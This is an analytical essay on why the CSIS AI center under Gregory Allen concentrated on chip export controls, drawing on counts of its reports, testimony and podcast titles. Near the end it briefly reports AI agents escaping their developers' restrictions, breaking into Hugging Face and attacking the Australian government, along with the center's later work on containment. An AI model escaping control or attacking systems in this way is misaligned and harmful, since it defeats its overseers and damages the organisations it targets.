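The table below groups 50 items by topic, based on their titles. The items come from five pages of CSIS's online list of the center's reports, testimony, podcasts and events. An item counts under chips if its title names chips, export controls or the chip supply chain, even if it also names something else. Allen's April 2025 testimony on DeepSeek counts too, because the debate over DeepSeek was largely about the controls.

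| Period | Chips and export controls | AI regulation, safety and domestic policy | Defense | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 24 to July 10, 2023 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| March 21 to April 22, 2025 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| May 28 to July 2, 2025 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| March 6 to April 13, 2026 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| September 24 to October 29, 2026 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 24 | 17 | 3 |

Chips account for 12 percent of the items. Some of the other totals are inflated by duplicates. For example, CSIS lists one conversation with the president of the defense company Shield AI three times, as an event, a transcript and a podcast. Counting duplicates once leaves about 40 items and raises the chip share to about 15 percent.

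Even 15 percent is probably too low. The five periods include nothing from 2022 or 2024, and they miss the weeks after the big rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, when the center had the most reason to write about chips. The spring 2025 period also begins just after Allen published his long reports on DeepSeek and on allied export laws. Allen and Hill's March 26 podcast page, *AI Action Plan RFI, California's AI Policy Working Group Report*, still advertised the report on allied export laws as the center's latest.

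The center's podcast gives a more continuous record. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The AI Policy Podcast* covers January 2024 to May 7, 2025, and another list of Allen's podcast continues to June 2026. The website adds six episodes from that autumn. The next table counts the titles that name each subject, and a title that names several subjects counts under each.

| Period | Host | Episodes | Chips or export controls | AI safety | Armed forces or weapons |
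|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Allen | 33 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| January 2025 to mid-April 2026 | Allen | 58 | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Late May to mid-June and September 24 to October 29, 2026 | Mehta | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the first 49 episodes (18 percent) name chips or export controls in their titles. Five others mention chip sales or the controls in their descriptions, and counting them would raise the share to 29 percent. In 2024, slightly more titles mentioned AI safety than chips. In 2025, the year of Trump's H20 and H200 decisions, far more mentioned chips.

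Allen's long papers focus much more on chips. Between October 2022 and March 2025 he wrote or co-wrote at least nine papers on chip controls or the chip supply chain. The center also published long papers on other subjects. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* covers uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside Air Force fighters, and *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Allen and Adamson, covers the 2024 meeting of governments on AI safety. But Allen wrote no such connected series on any other subject.

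Three of his five known statements for Congress or its advisory commission also dealt mainly with export controls or with China's AI industry:

- April 2023: China's defense technologies and what they meant for export controls
- September 2023: threats to national security from advanced technology in general
- undated, but after May 2023: Defense Department AI
- April 2025: DeepSeek
- December 2025: China's challenge to American AI leadership

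Citations are harder to compare, because a few prominent mentions don't show how often each topic was cited. The National (2025) relied on a CSIS report to explain the AI Diffusion Rule, and The Wire China introduced Allen as an authority on export controls. SEMICON Taiwan's biography of Allen names two of his CSIS reports, both on chip controls, and quotes The Economist as placing them "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy." Speaker biographies are written to flatter, and the former officials who have described how the rules came about do not credit either report. The biography is still good evidence of the work he wants to be known for.

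Chip controls therefore dominated Allen's long papers and testimony, and probably his reputation, but were never most of the center's output. The explanations below address only that narrower dominance.

### Allen's career

Allen worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center from February 2019 to April 2022, according to The Org's *Gregory Allen*. When CSIS hired him, it said that he had overseen the Defense Department's AI strategy, pushed for reforms to speed up its use of AI, and developed ways to govern AI ethically. None of these duties involved export controls. The center did produce many papers on military AI and AI ethics, as his background would suggest.

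Allen's career explains his point of view better than it explains his choice of subject. He defended the controls mainly as a matter of military and economic competition with China, a natural position for someone from the Pentagon. But he was interested in China before he joined the Pentagon's AI center. When he took that post, CNAS's *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (2019) praised a report on China's AI strategy that he had already written at CNAS.

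Allen kept to these subjects even with an audience that cared about other dangers. In *Fireside Chat with Gregory Allen* (Allen, 2025), he spoke to FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, about autonomous weapons, military networks and competition with China. His hosts may have asked him to cover these topics, since he was their expert on the Pentagon.

Allen's corporate work may have influenced how he argued. Before joining the Pentagon, he headed market analysis and competitive strategy at the space company Blue Origin, according to MWC Barcelona's *Speaker Bio*. Someone in that job studies which rivals can supply a product, who will buy it and what happens if a supplier drops out. Allen considered the same questions about a Chinese chip company in his October 2022 paper.

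He reasoned the same way in his 2023 interview with The Wire China. He said Chinese toolmakers look up the foreign suppliers behind an American machine and try to buy the parts from them directly. As he understood it, this would not work for lithography lenses because Zeiss had agreed to supply only ASML. His reasoning clearly resembles corporate strategy, but it is a guess that he learned the method at Blue Origin.

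The main evidence against explaining this focus by Allen's career is that CSIS's trade, economics and innovation programs also wrote at length about chip controls. Reinsch, Benson, Harithas, Shivakumar and Wessner came to the subject from other backgrounds, and several of them reached different conclusions. Allen's background may explain why the AI center took up chips, but many people in Washington would have found the subject important anyway.

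### Who paid

Schmidt Futures paid for the October 2022 paper. Its co-founder, Eric Schmidt, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose staff and recommendations helped lead to the rule. He therefore had an interest in the policy that the paper explained and largely praised. There is no evidence that he or his organization influenced what Allen wrote, and the paper criticized the government on six points. RAND, which helped pay for Allen's later studies of toolmakers' sales and allied law, had its own researchers working on AI chips. Its grants are the clearest sign that a funder supported chip research specifically, but they came two years after Allen had made chip controls his specialty.

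The center's founding money is an even weaker explanation. CSIS announced a $5 million commitment from its trustee Romesh Wadhwani in April 2023, though CSIS's *Launch Event* (2023) credited the donation to his foundation. The money came six months after Allen's best-known chip paper, so it can't have prompted the paper, though the paper may have helped attract the donation.

The Wadhwani Foundation works on jobs, skills and entrepreneurship in Asia, Africa and Latin America. In the announcement, Wadhwani spoke about AI's effects on jobs, science and politics as well as military strategy. CSIS mentioned semiconductors there, in a list that also included biotechnology. If the donor had wanted a chip program, chips would probably have dominated the center's output after April 2023, but they accounted for two of the ten items listed for that May to July.

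Money from chip or cloud companies would raise different questions. Allen usually asked for stricter controls, whereas donations from a company such as Nvidia or Lam Research might be expected to encourage criticism of them, because it loses Chinese customers when BIS tightens the rules. A cloud company could gain from stricter controls. If Nvidia's supply is limited, as Allen argued in 2025, they would leave more chips for American buyers.

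A convincing case for donor influence would need evidence that such a company gave the AI center a grant and that the center's conclusions then changed in ways that suited the donor. Acknowledgments often don't identify grants to the center specifically. The description of a June 2026 event on Allen's former podcast, for example, credits only "general support to CSIS."

### Rules that needed explaining

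The demand for explanations of the controls is better documented than any donor influence on the center's work. In their guide to the controls, Harithas and Schumacher of CSIS wrote that constant updates had made the rules hard for observers to keep up with and that existing explanations were often buried in technical detail. Nvidia made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, calling it a "200-plus-page regulatory morass, drafted in secret," according to The National.

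Officials drafted the rules in relative secrecy, so reporters and companies had to work out quickly what had changed. An analyst who had studied the previous version could answer faster than someone new to the rules. Allen's paper on the December 2024 package came out nine days after the package did. When the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in January 2025, the center released what it called an "emergency podcast" on January 13.

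The podcast's episode titles support this explanation. Chips or export controls appeared in 15 percent of titles in 2024, when BIS issued one big package near the end of the year, and in 28 percent from January 2025 to April 2026, when Trump's policy changed repeatedly. Of the twelve such titles after May 7, 2025, seven concerned the sale of particular American AI chips to China, mostly Nvidia's H20 and H200.

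The complexity of the chip rules does not fully explain why they took up so much of the center's work. The European Union's AI Act is also long and technical, and the center covered it regularly without Allen becoming known as its main interpreter. Law firms explained the chip rules too, but Allen also judged whether they would work. That may be why members of Congress and reporters wanted to hear from him, though this is an inference from the kind of questions they asked.

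### Invitations from Congress and the press

Invitations to testify could not have started the series. Allen published the October 2022 paper six months before his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, his first known statement on the subject for Congress or its advisers. *Advanced Technology* (Allen 2023), his statement to a Senate subcommittee, followed five months later.

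Invitations to testify probably helped keep the center focused on chip controls. A witness who has to defend a position before senators has good reason to study the subject further, and each new paper makes another invitation more likely. In December 2025 he cited five of his own chip papers in his notes for the Senate. Attention and research seem to have reinforced each other, though nobody at CSIS has described it that way.

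Congress also turned to the center for things other than chip controls. In June 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, launched his plan for AI legislation at a CSIS event, which appears in the center's listing as an event page, a transcript and a podcast. In a statement on Schumer's Senate website, Allen asked for steady funding for AI infrastructure shared across the Defense Department, or at least within each service, and objected to having every weapons program build its own computing systems.

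Demand from Congress shifted toward AI regulation in 2023, and six of the ten items in the center's listing for that summer dealt with AI governance or safety. Allen's long papers still concentrated on chips. Congress can therefore explain some of the center's events and podcasts, but Allen seems to have chosen the subject of his main research more independently.

### Evidence to argue from

Writers on chip controls in 2022 could use customs data, company accounts, factory capacity and chip specifications, and Allen used all of them. In 2023 he told The Wire China that the restricted chips made up about one percent of the world market by sales. He also reported that several companies spoke of "non-market demand" from China for chipmaking machines, meaning that customers bought the machines before they had a profitable use for them. He expected sales to China to fall later, and anyone with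 access to the toolmakers' accounts could check whether that happened.

Arguments about loss of control had no comparable record in 2022. There were no monthly counts of AI agents that had escaped their developers' restrictions, so a policy analyst would have had to argue from the behavior of weaker systems and from reasoning about future ones. Allen may have preferred a subject he could quantify because of his background in market analysis, though he has not given this as a reason.

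Good evidence can explain why Allen's chip papers were detailed and why readers found them useful. It explains less well why he started from one uncertain prediction about AI and left another aside, which is a serious weakness in this account. The controls rested on a prediction that AI would decide military and economic power, and in 2022 that prediction was also about systems that didn't exist yet. Allen accepted it in his first chip paper. Lack of data also did not stop the center from publishing Frank's 2023 essay on human extinction.

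After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the center published on containment within weeks. Its autumn podcasts covered an attack on the Australian government by OpenAI's agents and a growing number of AI cyber incidents. This is what one would expect if lack of evidence had held back its earlier writing on loss of control, but the test is only partial because the center had a different director and podcast host by then.

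### After Allen

When Mehta became director in November 2025, CSIS said the center would work on jobs and training, governing AI responsibly, and competition across data centers, AI models and applications. CSIS did not mention export controls in the announcement, although Mehta had written his doctoral dissertation on the rivalry with China.

The podcast kept covering chips after the director changed, with Allen still hosting. From the episode on Trump's H200 decision in December 2025 to Allen's farewell in April 2026, four of the 18 titles mentioned chips or export controls, about the same share as in his whole time as host. The four included an interview with Chris McGuire on common arguments against the controls and an episode on a Super Micro co-founder charged with smuggling Nvidia chips into China.

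None of the nine known episodes under Mehta has such a title. If he had kept to Allen's overall rate of 21 in 91, a run of nine without one would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time:

(70 ÷ 91)⁹ ≈ 0.09

The result suggests that the podcast's focus on chips depended more on Allen himself than on who directed the center. But nine episodes is a small sample, and podcast topics follow the news, which in the autumn of 2026 included many stories about escaped agents and new proposals to regulate AI companies. The list also has a gap from mid-June to late September, when Nvidia was starting to deliver H200s to China.

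The rest of the center's autumn work also dealt mostly with subjects other than chip controls. CSIS lists two analyses by Mehta, on agent containment and on the industry's plans to slow the development of the most advanced models, and a report he wrote with Christopher Collins on AI governance before the summit between Trump and Xi. China was still a major subject, but the center now approached it through diplomacy and drones, as in a commentary on what China was learning from the war in Ukraine. The center's web page still listed semiconductor export controls among its research themes.

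The listing stops on October 29, about two weeks before BIS announced its rule on rented computing. Kurland analyzed that rule promptly, which suggests that CSIS could still explain chip controls after Allen left, though the byline does not show that the AI center was involved.
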